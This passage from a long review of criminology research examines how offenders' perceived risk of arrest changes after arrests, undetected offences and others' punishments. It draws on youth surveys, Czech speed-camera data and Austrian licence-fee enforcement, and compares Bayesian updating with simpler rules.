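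Lochner found larger effects in the National Youth Survey, where he compared men's estimates in 1983 and 1986. Men who had attacked someone in between lowered their estimate for that crime by 19 points. The drop was 26 points for men who had broken into a building or vehicle and 12 points for petty theft. An arrest for a property or violent crime raised estimates by between 7 and 18 points, depending on the crime respondents were judging, but the increase was statistically significant only for break-ins. Under 2 per cent of the survey's 918 males had such an arrest over the three years, so the arrest effects are based on fewer than twenty people.

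Pogarsky, Kim and Paternoster also used the National Youth Survey and concluded that arrests had little effect on the perceived certainty of punishment for theft and assault, while offending lowered it. Lochner's estimates for those crimes are also compatible with arrest having no effect, so the disagreement is mostly over how much weight to give a positive but very imprecise estimate. *Deterring Delinquents*, by Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga, reports that an earlier study of high-school students by Pogarsky, Piquero and Paternoster (2004) did find that an arrest raised perceived certainty, particularly for those who had started with low estimates.

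The imprecision weakens Lochner's best argument against two rival explanations of the experiential effect: that estimates fell before the offence, or that offenders became harder to catch. He argues that neither explains why people with an arrest report a higher risk than those without one, whereas learning explains both this finding and the experiential effect. His logic is good, but the arrest finding is the less secure of the two and loses statistical significance when he removes stable differences between people.

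### Denver

Matsueda and colleagues used a sample with far more police contact. The Denver Youth Survey drew its respondents from disorganised neighbourhoods with high arrest rates, and the analysis covers 1,459 young people aged 11 to 20. For each respondent, the researchers divided the number of times police had ever arrested or questioned that person by the number of offences the person reported for the past year. They treated offenders with no police contact separately, because their ratio is zero however often they offended.

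The table shows the difference between each group's perceived risk and that of young people who reported no offences, adjusted for the previous year's estimate, background and friends' offending. "Caught" here means arrested or questioned.

| Record | Theft (points) | Violence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught for up to 5% of offences | −15.7 | −15.5 |
| Caught for 6 to 25% | −8.4 | −11.6 |
| Caught for more than 25% | −1.1 (n.s.) | −4.3 (n.s.) |
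| Never caught, up to 2 offences | +1.1 (n.s.) | −2.2 (n.s.) |
| Never caught, 3 to 9 offences | −3.8 (n.s.) | −8.5 |
| Never caught, 10 or more offences | −10.0 | −10.7 |

(n.s. = not statistically distinguishable from zero)

Estimates rise with the share of offences that led to police contact, and fall with the number of offences that never did. Young people whom the police had never caught were less optimistic than those whom they had caught occasionally. This is because anyone who had police contact for 5 per cent or less of their offences must have reported at least twenty offences, and one contact in forty offences is better evidence of safety than none in ten.

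The Denver results are the clearest survey evidence that people respond to their rate of detection, but they partly compare different people. Some of the prolific offenders may always have thought that arrest was unlikely. Adjusting for the previous year's estimate corrects for this imperfectly because the answers are noisy, with a correlation of about 0.33 from one year to the next. Matsueda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures were too crude to show the exact shape of the relationship. They tested whether estimates moved steadily in the right direction, which is a much weaker claim than that people follow Bayes' rule.

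### Serious offenders

Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, came closer to testing the rule itself. They fitted a Bayesian model to the Pathways to Desistance sample, whose members had all been found guilty of serious offences. Among people who committed one crime, being arrested for it raised perceived risk by 6.3 per cent compared with not being arrested. If this means percentage points, as seems likely, their prior beliefs were about as firm as if they were based on fifteen offences, which is somewhat firmer than Lochner's results imply for teenagers. A more experienced group should hold firmer beliefs, but the two surveys are too different for the comparison to be strong evidence of this.

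The signal in their model is the ratio of arrests to crimes. In a later summary, Loughran and colleagues put the average effect of an arrest at about 5 per cent divided by the number of crimes committed, so one arrest among ten crimes would raise the estimate by half a percentage point. They also report that undetected offending lowered perceived risk.

Anwar and Loughran found that experienced offenders responded less to an arrest, as the rule predicts. Loughran and colleagues suggest that some people far into a criminal career may be so sure of their arrest rate that another arrest does not change their estimate. An arrest would not deter these people by raising their perceived risk, but they might still fear the punishment, and they would still respond to a higher risk if they came to believe in it.

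It is less clear whether an arrest for one crime changes the perceived risk of others. Loughran and colleagues say that an arrest appeared to affect perceived risk only for the same type of crime, either aggressive crimes such as assault or crimes committed for income such as theft. Anwar and Loughran's original abstract is more cautious. It reports that an arrest for an aggressive crime raised perceived risk for both types, perhaps slightly more for aggressive ones, and describes updating as partly but not completely specific to the crime. The cautious version is safer, and it fits Lochner's finding in the National Youth Survey. When he counted arrests for any offence, including vagrancy and other petty offences, the effect on beliefs about more serious crimes was generally smaller and not significant.

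If learning were entirely specific to each crime, a crackdown on burglary would not make anyone more afraid of being arrested for assault, and burglars might switch to crimes that the police were watching less closely. If learning partly carries over, some of the added fear spreads to other crimes.

A change of five or six percentage points in perceived risk may have no effect on behaviour, depending on the starting estimate. Loughran and colleagues report that, in the Pathways data, higher perceived risk was not associated with less offending among people who put the risk below 30 per cent. Between 30 and 90 per cent, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 per cent it fell more steeply. An arrest that raises someone's estimate from 15 to 21 per cent is therefore unlikely to change what he does, and the most frequent offenders in the sample had the lowest estimates.

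### Why the same arrest teaches some people more

Under the Bayesian rule, two people who reason the same way can respond very differently to the same arrest if one started with a lower estimate or was less sure of it. Thomas, Loughran and Piquero, in *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating*, extended Anwar and Loughran's model to ask whether individual characteristics could explain differences in risk perception among serious young offenders. This is hard to answer because a characteristic may be related to updating only through experience. If impulsive teenagers offend more, for instance, they will have more evidence by the time of any given arrest and should respond less to it, even if impulsiveness has no effect on learning.

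Morality is harder for the Bayesian account to explain. The Duisburg adolescents with weak morals responded more to a change in their detection rate. The Max Planck Institute's *Morals Influence Whether Police Encounters Deter Young Offenders* attributes this to people with strong morals rarely or never considering crime, which makes the risk irrelevant to them. But the Bayesian formula doesn't depend on whether a person intends to use the estimate. The account could still fit if people update only the beliefs they need. That assumption is reasonable, but it limits the rule to people who are paying attention.

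Loughran and colleagues also describe groups with high, medium and low rates of offending in the Pathways sample. The high-rate group perceived the least risk and the low-rate group the most, and the groups' average estimates had not converged after 36 months. If all three groups had faced the same true risk and kept learning about it, their estimates should have moved closer together. The groups may have faced different risks. The low-rate group may also have offended too little to correct its high estimate, as the hot-stove effect would predict.

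### Bayesian learning or a simpler rule?

People could raise their estimates after an arrest and lower them after an escape without using Bayes' rule. They could instead follow a rule of thumb that moves the estimate one-eleventh of the way towards 100 per cent after each arrest and one-eleventh of the way towards zero after each escape. Starting from 30 per cent, an arrest would raise the estimate to 36.4 per cent and an escape would lower it to 27.3 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same figures for the novice, so no study of a single arrest could tell the two methods apart.

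Bayes' rule and the rule of thumb diverge as experience accumulates. A Bayesian responds less to each new event, and a veteran moves his estimate only 1/101 of the way towards 100 per cent after an arrest, or towards zero after an escape. Under the rule of thumb the response never shrinks, so an arrest takes a veteran from 30 to 36 per cent, just as it does a novice. Anwar and Loughran found that experienced offenders respond less to an arrest, which supports Bayes' rule. But Pogarsky, Kim and Paternoster found that earlier offending did not weaken the influence of recent offending, which fits the rule of thumb better. Although one finding concerns arrests and the other offending, Bayes' rule implies that the response to both should shrink with experience.

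The evidence on age is similarly mixed. In Denver, 15-year-olds' estimates were more stable from year to year (a correlation of 0.45) than 11-year-olds' (0.25). This could be because beliefs become firmer with evidence, or because older children understand the question better. In the 1997 youth survey, Lochner found no sign that older respondents' beliefs matched local arrest rates more closely.

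The order of events also matters under the rule of thumb but not under Bayes' rule. If the novice is arrested once in ten offences, his Bayesian estimate is 20 per cent no matter when the arrest occurs. Under the rule of thumb, he ends at about 15 per cent if the arrest came first and about 21 per cent if it came last, because later events count for more. Researchers cannot detect this difference from yearly totals of arrests and offences. They need to know when the arrest happened and how many escapes followed it.

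People also differ in how confident they are in their estimates. Two people who both say 50 per cent should react differently to an arrest if one is sure and the other is guessing, and a rule that uses only the estimate cannot account for this. To test whether confidence matters, interviewers would have to ask people for a range as well as a number. Loughran and colleagues describe a study that measured uncertainty by the spread of a person's answers across different crimes, but this is a weak substitute, since someone may be quite sure that assault is riskier than theft.

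Under Bayes' rule, the change in the estimate depends on $n - tE$, so one arrest offsets $1/E$ offences, or two offences at an estimate of 50 per cent and ten at 10 per cent. When Lochner used the number of thefts and arrests in the 1997 survey instead of a simple yes or no, one arrest offset about nine or ten thefts in his two simpler models. Bayes' rule would give that result for people who thought the risk was 10 to 12 per cent, which is close to the real arrest rate and far below the 50 per cent that thieves gave on average. The thieves may have had a better idea of their risk than their answers suggest, but it is at least as likely that a few men with a very large number of thefts made each theft appear to matter less than it did. The estimates are also imprecise.

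Even good evidence for the rule of thumb would not show that people reason badly. The Bayesian formulas assume that the true risk stays the same, which makes an arrest ten years ago as informative as one last week. But police forces change tactics, offenders move to new neighbourhoods, and a boy who becomes an adult faces a different court. Offenders who know this should give old evidence less weight, and an experienced offender who still reacts strongly to an arrest may be right to do so.

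## How long does the lesson of being caught last?

If an arrest deters someone by raising his estimate of the risk, that effect lasts only as long as the estimate stays high. Surveys of young offenders suggest that most of the increase disappears within about a year. But drivers near Prague were still driving more slowly two years after a speeding ticket.

### Why a perfect learner would not forget

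Under the Bayesian rule, time alone does not change a person's estimate of his risk. The novice who gives up stealing after an arrest should still put his risk at 36 per cent ten years later.

A real person will probably remember being arrested, but the arrest may no longer come to mind when an interviewer asks him about risk. If it doesn't, he gives the answer he would have given before the arrest.

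An offender may also think that enforcement changes over time. If he believes the police arrested him during a temporary crackdown, he should lower his estimate of the risk of being caught as the months pass, even if he remembers the arrest perfectly. This applies only if he expects the risk to return to normal. If he thinks the risk is as likely to have risen as fallen, his estimate should stay the same, but he should become less sure of it, and it will change more the next time he is caught or avoids detection.

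The remaining possibility is that he goes on stealing and gets away with it. After ten more thefts without an arrest, the novice's estimate falls from 36 to 19 per cent. Had he also escaped the first time, it would now be 14 per cent. The arrest made a difference of 9 percentage points at first and makes a difference of 5 now, although he remembers everything and reasons correctly. (Animals, too, often resume a punished behaviour once the punishment stops.)

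People who stop offending after being caught provide the best test of why the lesson fades, because they have no new experiences of escaping detection. If their estimates of the risk of being caught also fall again, they must have forgotten, expected enforcement to relax, or learned something from other people.

### Recent arrests and older ones

Psychologists have found that new information often changes people's perceptions at once, but that people then drift back towards their earlier beliefs. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026), an article in the journal *Criminology*, tests whether this happens after an arrest, using data from the Pathways to Desistance study and the Denver Youth Survey. Each interview asks about a period of past time, called the recall period. Researchers can therefore compare respondents arrested a few weeks before the interview with those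 arrested near the start of the period.

Respondents with a recent arrest raised their risk estimates by a relatively large and statistically significant amount. For those arrested earlier in the recall period, the effect was small and not significant. The article also plots the estimated effect against time since the arrest, using a smoothing method that doesn't assume any particular shape. The curves show that perceived risk rises immediately after an arrest and that this increase shrinks over time.

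If this is right, the arrest effects in earlier studies are averages of large effects soon after arrest and small ones later. Suppose an arrest raises perceived risk by 12 points on the day and the effect halves every three months. If arrests are spread evenly over the year before the interview, a yearly survey will find an average effect of about 4 points, although the effect is close to 12 points in the first week and less than one point after a year. The modest effects that Lochner and others found could therefore reflect a strong but brief reaction.

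The comparison doesn't establish that people forget. Someone arrested ten months ago has had ten months to commit further offences and get away with them, so some of the decline could appear even if people remembered everything and updated by Bayes' rule. The two groups may also differ in other ways. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ, although the declining curves make chance a less likely explanation. The result still fits the rule of thumb, which gives later events more weight, better than it fits Bayes' rule with a fixed catch rate.

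### Lochner's persistence estimate

Lochner approached the question from the other end, by measuring how much of one year's belief survives into the next. His model for the young men in the 1997 youth survey amounts to

$$\hat{p}_t = (1-\theta)\,p^* + \theta\,\hat{p}_{t-1} + \text{new evidence}$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is this year's estimate of the risk, $\hat{p}_{t-1}$ is last year's, and $p^*$ is a personal baseline, the level the estimate returns to if nothing else happens. The new evidence includes any offences and arrests since the last interview. The number $\theta$ measures how strongly changes in the estimate persist. A Bayesian learner has a $\theta$ of 1 and never returns to a baseline. If $\theta$ is zero, last year's evidence has no effect on this year's estimate.

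Lochner's estimate of $\theta$ fell from about 0.3 to below 0.04 when he removed stable differences between people. Such differences raise the estimate because a boy who always answers 80 and another who always answers 30 make answers look persistent even if neither retains anything he learns. Taken literally, the lower figure means that young men retain almost nothing they learn from an arrest or an escape by the next interview. New escapes are not an obvious explanation, because the model accounts separately for each year's reported offences and arrests. Lochner suggests that people may have short memories, or that they keep receiving strong signals, unseen by the researcher, that their risk is at its baseline.

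Lochner also warns that the figure may be low because the answers are noisy. Suppose an arrest permanently raises a boy's real belief from 50 to 60 per cent, but his answers vary randomly by 20 points between interviews. Nearly all of the movement in his answers is noise, which doesn't carry over from one year to the next. A researcher who looks only at that movement will conclude that his beliefs don't last. Removing the stable differences makes this worse, because it discards the most dependable part of the answers and keeps the noise. He considered correcting for this with answers from still earlier interviews, but that halved his sample and gave extremely noisy results.

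He therefore built a fuller model of beliefs, thefts and arrests that explicitly allowed for error in the answers. Persistence in this model was 0.07 without that allowance and 0.40 with it. The table shows how much of a change in belief would remain under each of his estimates.

| Estimate | Persistence per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
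| Stable differences removed | under 0.04 | under 4% | under 0.2% | almost nothing |
| Simple comparison of yearly answers | about 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Answer errors modelled | 0.40 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Bayesian learner, for comparison | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figure of 0.40 is the most believable because it allows for the large amount of error that the answers clearly contain, but it depends on a strong assumption. Once Lochner allowed for this error, his estimates showed almost no unexplained change in real beliefs, so he assumed that there was none and that beliefs changed only with events in the data, such as a theft, an arrest or a move to a new area. But a boy may also change his mind because of a television programme or a cousin's story.

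Lochner simulated what would happen if everyone's estimate rose by five percentage points at age ten. Beliefs and the crime rate both took about five years to return to where they would otherwise have been, but most of the rise in the estimate disappeared early. At a persistence of 0.40, two of the five points are left after one year and less than one after two.

This is roughly compatible with the Criminology article. An effect that shrinks to 40 per cent of its original size in a year halves in about nine months, and an already modest arrest effect would then be hard to detect in a survey. The Duisburg adolescents' risk estimates also returned to a baseline after they stopped offending, though by rising rather than falling. Together, these results make it unlikely that young people permanently store each arrest and escape, as the simple Bayesian model requires.

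### Speeding tickets near Prague

The best evidence that a punishment can have a lasting effect comes from Říčany, a town of 16,000 people outside Prague. In 2014 it began using automatic cameras on five commuter roads to record every passing car and calculate its average speed over several hundred metres. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, analysed 26 million of these journeys by more than 1.3 million cars. Their data include legal driving and unpunished speeding as well as ticketed offences, whereas most studies of reoffending have data only on the people whom the police catch again.

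Punishment usually changes an offender's incentives as well as his beliefs. A second conviction often brings a heavier penalty than the first, which gives even a fully informed offender a new reason to stop. In Říčany, the fines were about 40 or 85 dollars and didn't rise with previous tickets. The tickets didn't lead to licence suspensions, and insurers weren't told about them. A driver who already knew the system had no new reason to slow down after a ticket, so any change in his driving probably came from learning.

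The police sent tickets only to cars travelling at least 14 km/h over the limit, and kept this threshold secret. Dušek and Traxler compared cars whose highest speed over four months was just below the threshold with cars just above it. Drivers who didn't know the threshold could hardly have tried to stay just below it, so the two groups should have been alike apart from the ticket. In the months that followed, a ticket cut the share of journeys above the speed limit from about 30 to 20 per cent, and the share fast enough for another ticket from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent.

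Dušek and Traxler followed the same cars before and after their first ticket to see how long the effect of a ticket lasted. They left out the journey that led to the ticket, because drivers tend to be slower after an unusually fast trip even if they aren't punished. Speeding fell by 7 percentage points in the first week and settled at about 10 points below its earlier level of 27 per cent. For 4,291 cars that used the roads regularly, they extended the comparison to two years and found no return towards the old speeds. The effect was, if anything, slightly larger in the second year. In a later paper on how quickly the authorities send tickets, they again found an immediate and persistent fall.

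The size of the fine mattered much less. The fine more than doubled at 23 km/h over the limit, but drivers just above that cutoff didn't slow down significantly more than drivers just below it. Traxler said in the Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* that the amount was not important for the change in behaviour. This is a little too strong, because far fewer cars were near the higher cutoff, and the version of the study published in 2022 describes the additional effect as small but imprecisely estimated. In light traffic, the higher fine did seem to reduce speeding further.

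Dušek and Traxler explain both results by what they call coarse updating. A driver who receives a ticket concludes that the cameras punish speeding and raises his expected penalty for every speed above the limit, rather than working out which speeds are safe. If drivers had learned more precisely, many would have settled just below 14 km/h over the limit, where speeding went unpunished, but the data show no such cluster. A low fine is enough to teach drivers that speeding is punished, so a high fine adds little.

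After a ticket, cars still broke the limit on about a fifth of their journeys, and only about one in a hundred of those journeys was fast enough for another ticket. These many escapes didn't make drivers bolder, which fits less well with ordinary learning from experience. Escapes may have made them bolder before the first ticket, since cars went faster and faster in the journeys leading up to it. Perhaps drivers don't count going slightly over the limit as an offence they have got away with.

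### Do beliefs fade while behaviour lasts?

Dušek and Traxler regard the two-year result as evidence against forgetting, but they did not ask drivers how likely they thought they were to be caught. A driver who gets used to a lower speed may keep to it long after he has stopped thinking about the ticket. His perceived risk could then fall, as the surveys suggest, without any change in his speed. In Lochner's simulation, crime rises again as perceived risk falls because his model makes crime depend on current beliefs and omits habit, so it cannot settle whether the change in behavior can outlast the change in belief.

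A simpler explanation is that the cameras stand in plain view and, as Dušek and Traxler acknowledge in a footnote, may serve as constant reminders. A commuter passes them several times a week, whereas a teenager arrested for theft may see nothing for months that brings the arrest to mind. The second tickets that some cars received during the two years could also hide some forgetting, as could slower traffic ahead, which may have held other cars back.

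A driver can also learn more about future risk from one camera ticket than a thief can from one arrest. Almost every car above the threshold got a ticket, and the system stayed much the same for years, so one ticket was enough to teach a driver that the cameras worked. The risk of arrest for a theft is perhaps one in ten and depends on the place, the victim and the police officer, so one arrest is poor evidence about the risk of the next theft.

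Most ticketed drivers were not habitual offenders. About one in six of the ticketed cars later received another ticket, and among these cars speeding fell by only 3 to 6 points in the ten weeks after the first. The comparison is partly circular, because cars that don't slow down are more likely to be caught again. Even so, the serious offenders in the Pathways sample may resemble this minority more than they resemble the average commuter.

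The effect of punishment on driving can fade quickly too. In Finland, speeding fines depend on income once a driver exceeds the limit by more than 20 km/h, so a small difference in speed can mean a much larger fine. Kaila found that fines 200 euros larger reduced reoffending by 20 per cent over the next six months, but the effect had disappeared after twelve. This is consistent with the Říčany result, because Kaila measured the effect of a larger fine among drivers who were all fined, while Dušek and Traxler's lasting effect came from receiving a ticket at all. Drivers may remember being caught for longer than they remember the size of the fine.

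The differences between cameras and arrests are enough to explain why the lesson of a camera ticket lasts and that of an arrest seems not to, without assuming that people's behaviour diverges from their perceived risk. To test this explanation directly, researchers would have to track ticketed drivers' perceived risk over the same two years as their speeds, and include some drivers who no longer passed the cameras.

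## What do people learn from what happens to others?

People can revise their perceived sanction risk when they hear that someone else was caught or got away. The evidence is uneven. Austrian households started paying their television licence fees after inspectors caught other people in the same municipality, but it is unclear whether young American men learned anything from their brothers' arrests.

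### Four kinds of experience

Stafford and Warr (1993), in *A Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argued that the traditional line between deterring the person punished (specific deterrence) and deterring everyone else (general deterrence) is less clear than it looks. They classified experiences rather than people, which gives four kinds. For a man who shoplifts, they might be these:

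| | Punishment | Punishment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The police arrest him | He steals and nobody notices |
| Vicarious | The police arrest his friend | His friend steals and nobody notices |

The same person can have direct and indirect experience of both punishment and avoiding it. A man may have been arrested once and gotten away with six thefts, and have a cousin in jail and a friend who steals every week without getting caught. All of this can affect his estimate of the risk, so there is little point in asking whether specific or general deterrence applies to him. In *Reconceptualizing Deterrence*, Paternoster and Piquero (1995) reviewed and tested the account that both can affect the same person at once and that some people respond more to one than to the other.

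The traditional distinction between specific and general deterrence also leaves out the effect of getting away with an offence. Under it, a man who has never stolen and a man who has stolen fifty times without an arrest count as the same, because neither has been punished. If a researcher measures specific deterrence by comparing arrested thieves with thieves who escaped arrest, the arrested thieves will report a higher risk partly because escaping lowered the other group's estimates, as it seems to have done in Lochner's results for the 1997 youth survey.

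Economists use "general deterrence" in yet another sense. Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart (2022) point out in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime* that in most economic models the term means the fear of a fixed and known expected punishment, so people in these models have nothing to learn about it.

### How much should a friend's arrest count?

Suppose a young man who reasons by Bayes' rule hears that the police have arrested a friend for theft. He is unsure of his own risk of arrest and of his friend's, and his beliefs about each have the same mean $E$ and variance $V$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation he expects between the two risks. If $\rho$ is 1, he thinks that they face the same risk, whatever it is. If $\rho$ is zero, his friend's risk gives him no information about his own. The calculation for his own arrest or escape then becomes

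$$E_{\text{friend's arrest}} = E + \rho\,\frac{V}{E} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{friend's escape}} = E - \rho\,\frac{V}{1-E}$$

A friend's arrest or escape changes a person's estimate by $\rho$ times as much as his own would. The novice from the earlier example would raise his estimate from 30 to 36.4 per cent after his own arrest. A friend's arrest would also raise it to 36.4 per cent if $\rho$ is 1, but only to 31.6 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.25.

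One person's risk of being caught should correlate strongly with another's when it depends mainly on the authorities, and weakly when it depends mainly on the offender. A working speed camera records every car that passes, so one driver's ticket is good evidence about another driver's risk. A burglar's risk depends on which house he chooses, how quickly he works and whether he talks about it afterwards, so he can reasonably blame another burglar's arrest on carelessness. Lochner suggests that if the true risk varies greatly between people, a person's own record should influence his beliefs most.

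People also give more weight to their own experience than to other people's even when both are equally informative. Miceli and colleagues cite experiments by Simonsohn and others that found this in economic games. So if a burglar ignores his friend's arrest, we can't tell from that alone whether he is right about his own skill or just finds the arrest easy to dismiss.

### Friends and family

Piquero and Pogarsky (2002), in *Beyond Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence*, found that both avoiding punishment and knowing of others who avoided it were associated with more offending. Having little experience of either strongly discouraged offending. They also found that these experiences affected behaviour by changing perceived risk. Impulsive people responded mainly to their own experiences, while less impulsive people paid more attention to other people's.

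In *Intentions to Offend*, a study of drink-driving, Sitren and Applegate (2006) noted that earlier research had consistently found that punishment avoidance predicted offending. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The police miss most offences, so a person's number of unpunished offences is nearly the same as his total, and people who have offended often continue whether or not they have learned anything about the risk. Vicarious avoidance, or knowing others who have gone unpunished, has a similar problem. Someone who knows many unpunished drunk drivers has many friends who drink and drive, and he may copy them or may have chosen them because he already did the same. A change in perceived risk is therefore better evidence of learning than a change in offending.

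Wilson, Paternoster and Loughran (2017), in *Direct and Indirect Experiential Effects in an Updating Model of Deterrence*, studied perceived risk in the Pathways sample of serious young offenders. They extended Anwar and Loughran's model to include both the respondent's own crimes and arrests and those of his family. Other things equal, perceived risk was lowest when family members had committed crimes without being arrested. But having relatives who committed crimes seemed to lower perceived risk even when the police had arrested them. Respondents with poor impulse control gave more weight to their own experience than to their relatives'.

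Under Bayes' rule, a relative's arrest need not raise a respondent's estimate of the risk of arrest if the police arrested the relative less often than the respondent expected. The result could also reflect differences between families, because Wilson and colleagues used random-effects models, which draw on differences between people as well as changes within them. Some families may contain more offenders and also share a belief that arrest is unlikely.

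In the National Youth Survey, Pogarsky, Kim and Paternoster found that friends' offending lowered the perceived certainty of punishment for stealing but not for attacking someone. One possible reason is that an assault victim can often identify the attacker. The risk would then depend heavily on the particular victim, so a friend's escape from punishment would be poor evidence of the risk in another assault.

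### Brothers and strangers

The 1997 youth survey included some pairs of brothers, so Lochner could test whether young men's perceived risk of arrest for car theft changed with their brothers' crimes and arrests. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Brother sold drugs | Brother stole something worth over $50 | Brother arrested for theft |
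|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief since last year | −8.0 (3.1) | +6.8 (4.3) | −3.8 (7.2) |
| Present belief, adjusted for last year's | −10.6 (3.1) | +2.3 (4.2) | +1.7 (8.0) |
| The same, also removing stable differences between people | −3.9 (7.3) | −3.1 (5.4) | −13.8 (14.3) |

Perceived risk fell when a brother sold drugs, at least in the first two rows. It did not reliably fall when a brother stole, which is strange because theft is much closer to what the survey asked about. A brother's arrest had no reliable effect either, and two of the three estimates are negative. The abstract on the cover of the revised paper goes beyond these results, stating that beliefs respond to a brother's crimes and arrests much as they do to a man's own. The paper's inner abstract and text are more accurate, reporting an effect of siblings' crimes but no effect of their arrests.

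Even so, these figures are too imprecise to show that a brother's arrest has no effect. Only 27 per cent of respondents had a sibling in the sample, and in any given year fewer than 2 per cent of the young men reported an arrest for theft. The estimate in the second row is compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 17. This range includes the 9-point effect of a man's own arrest.

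Lochner also tested whether people learn from what happens to strangers. He reasoned that crime victims often find out whether the police caught the offender, and that the police usually had not. If people treated this as evidence about their own risk of arrest, victims should lower their estimates. In the National Youth Survey, they did not measurably do so. For thefts of more than 50 dollars, victims' estimates were if anything nearly 4 points higher than other people's, whereas the novice's degree of certainty implies that his estimate would fall by about 5 points after he escaped once himself. Lochner admits that this is not an ideal test, partly because the survey didn't record whether an arrest followed. Still, the result suggests that people give little weight to what happens to a random offender, which is reasonable if they think risk depends on the individual.

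### Television licences in Austria

Evading the Austrian television fee takes little skill, so when one evader is caught, others should be able to learn something about their own risk. In 2005 and 2006, every household with a working television or radio had to register and pay the fee, which was 206 to 263 euros a year for the full licence. About 94 per cent had registered. The fee agency compared its records with residence data, wrote to unregistered households and sent inspectors to those that did not reply. The inspectors wore no uniforms, drove their own cars and did not announce their visits, so most people could learn about an inspection elsewhere in town only by hearing about it.

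Rincke and Traxler (2009), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, measured how many other households registered voluntarily when inspectors caught evaders in their municipality. A simple comparison would be misleading because inspectors may prefer places where few people register voluntarily. Rincke and Traxler therefore used differences in enforcement caused by an unusually snowy winter. Inspectors earned 20 euros for each new registration and nothing for travel, so when it snowed heavily they avoided the mountains and worked in lower-lying places. The snow thus changed how many evaders they caught for reasons unrelated to how honest the residents were.

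Across 1,275 municipalities, each detection led to about 0.36 additional voluntary registrations, or roughly one for every three detections. The margin of error is wide, from about one for every seven detections to one for every two. In a municipality of 1,000 households, about 60 would typically be evading the fee. If inspectors caught 20 of them, about seven of the other 40 would register. Rincke and Traxler reported the same ratio in the version published in 2011.

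Some of these households might have seen an inspector at a neighbour's door or missed a visit themselves. To reduce this problem, Rincke and Traxler counted only households that had sent in a paper form from a public office or a bank. In smaller municipalities, they also left out registrations from the same building as a detected household or within a 50-metre circle around one. The estimates remained between 0.29 and 0.36, and the researchers concluded that the news spread mainly through conversation.

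It is less clear why people responded to the inspections than how they heard about them. Rincke and Traxler did not measure perceived risk, and they note that detections could also make evasion seem more shameful or lead people to imitate neighbours who pay. Imitation seems the weakest explanation, because 20 detections among 1,000 households would raise compliance only from 94 to 96 per cent, which hardly anyone would notice. Perceived risk is more plausible because inspectors worked from lists of unregistered households, so a detection nearby meant that an inspector was in the area and might have other local addresses on his list.

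Francesco Drago, Friederike Mengel and Christian Traxler later studied the same fee in a randomised trial that sent letters to suspected evaders. According to the Hertie School's *Contagious compliance*, their data covered more than 500,000 households, and the letters also encouraged compliance among neighbours who had not received them. Random assignment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than snowfall does. However, a letter is only a warning, so the trial doesn't show whether the effect of an actual punishment would also spread.

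Taxpayers may learn from each other in a similar way. Rincke and Traxler describe a laboratory experiment by Alm and colleagues in which participants had no official information about the audit risk. They adjusted the income they reported in response to what they heard from other participants. In some other tax experiments, however, subjects ignored one another's audits.

### When a whole neighbourhood learns

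If people learn from their acquaintances, past crime in a neighbourhood can affect its residents' current beliefs about sanction risk. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah 1990; journal version 1991) models people who estimate this risk from limited information, mostly their own experience and that of people they know. (Lochner describes the model as using only other people's experience, but the paper's abstract includes both.) Sah used the model to study why crime rates might differ between social groups in similar economic conditions.

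On two hypothetical streets, the true risk of arrest for theft is 10 per cent. Every boy starts with the novice's estimate of 30 per cent, treats other people's thefts as fully informative and will steal if his estimate drops below 20 per cent. On the first street, each boy hears about twenty thefts and two arrests, which lowers his estimate to 17 per cent. On the second, he hears about two thefts and no arrests, which lowers it to only 25 per cent. Boys on the first street start stealing, so the next group of boys has more thefts to hear about. Boys on the second street don't steal, so they never find out that the risk is so low.

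The result depends on the boys overestimating the risk at the start. If they had started at 5 per cent with the same certainty, those on the first street would have raised their estimate to about 8 per cent, and those on the second would have lowered it to about 4. More information about other people's crimes can therefore increase or reduce offending, depending on what people believed before. Miceli and colleagues similarly show that overall crime can be higher or lower when people revise their beliefs after observing others.

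People's estimates also depend on which cases they hear about. A novice who knows about all ten of his friends' thefts, one of which ended in arrest, should lower his estimate from 30 to 20 per cent. If his friends keep quiet about their successes and he hears only about the arrest, he will raise it to 36 per cent. People whose friends boast about their thefts probably hear about more escapes than people who learn about crime from the news, which may be one reason people who don't offend give higher estimates of the risk.

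## Why do some offenders report lower risk after being punished?

In some surveys, people who have been punished give lower estimates of their sanction risk than people who haven't, or say they are more likely to offend. This is odd, because getting caught is evidence that the authorities catch people. Similarly, among Horney and Marshall's Nebraska prisoners, the men with more arrests tended to give lower risk estimates for every crime.

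Greg Pogarsky and Alex Piquero examined two explanations in *Can Punishment Encourage Offending?* (2003), a study of drinking and driving. According to the resetting account, a driver whom the police have just caught thinks he would have to be very unlucky to be caught again, so he lowers his estimate of the risk. According to the selection account, the police mostly catch the most active offenders, who already thought the risk was low, and punishment doesn't lower anyone's estimate.

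The study was preliminary, and its results did not clearly support either explanation. Lochner lists it among studies that measure intended or likely offending rather than actual offending. The case for resetting therefore depends mainly on whether arrested people reason like gamblers and whether their estimates of sanction risk fall in surveys that follow them over time.

### How active offenders can produce the pattern

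Selection can make punished people report much lower risk than unpunished people, even if punishment raises perceived risk. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 100 are habitual drunk drivers. These 100 each drive drunk 20 times a year and put the risk of being caught at 10 per cent per trip. The other 900 each drive drunk once a year and put the risk at 40 per cent. The true risk is 2 per cent per trip for everyone.

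| | Habitual drivers | Occasional drivers | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught during the year | 33 | 18 | 21% |
| Not caught | 67 | 882 | 38% |

No student in this example has changed their estimate of the risk, yet the punished students' average is 17 points lower than the others'. If being caught had raised each punished student's estimate by five points, their average would be 26 per cent, still well below the others' 38. A researcher who surveyed these students only once, at the end of the year, could then easily conclude that punishment had lowered their estimates when it had raised them.

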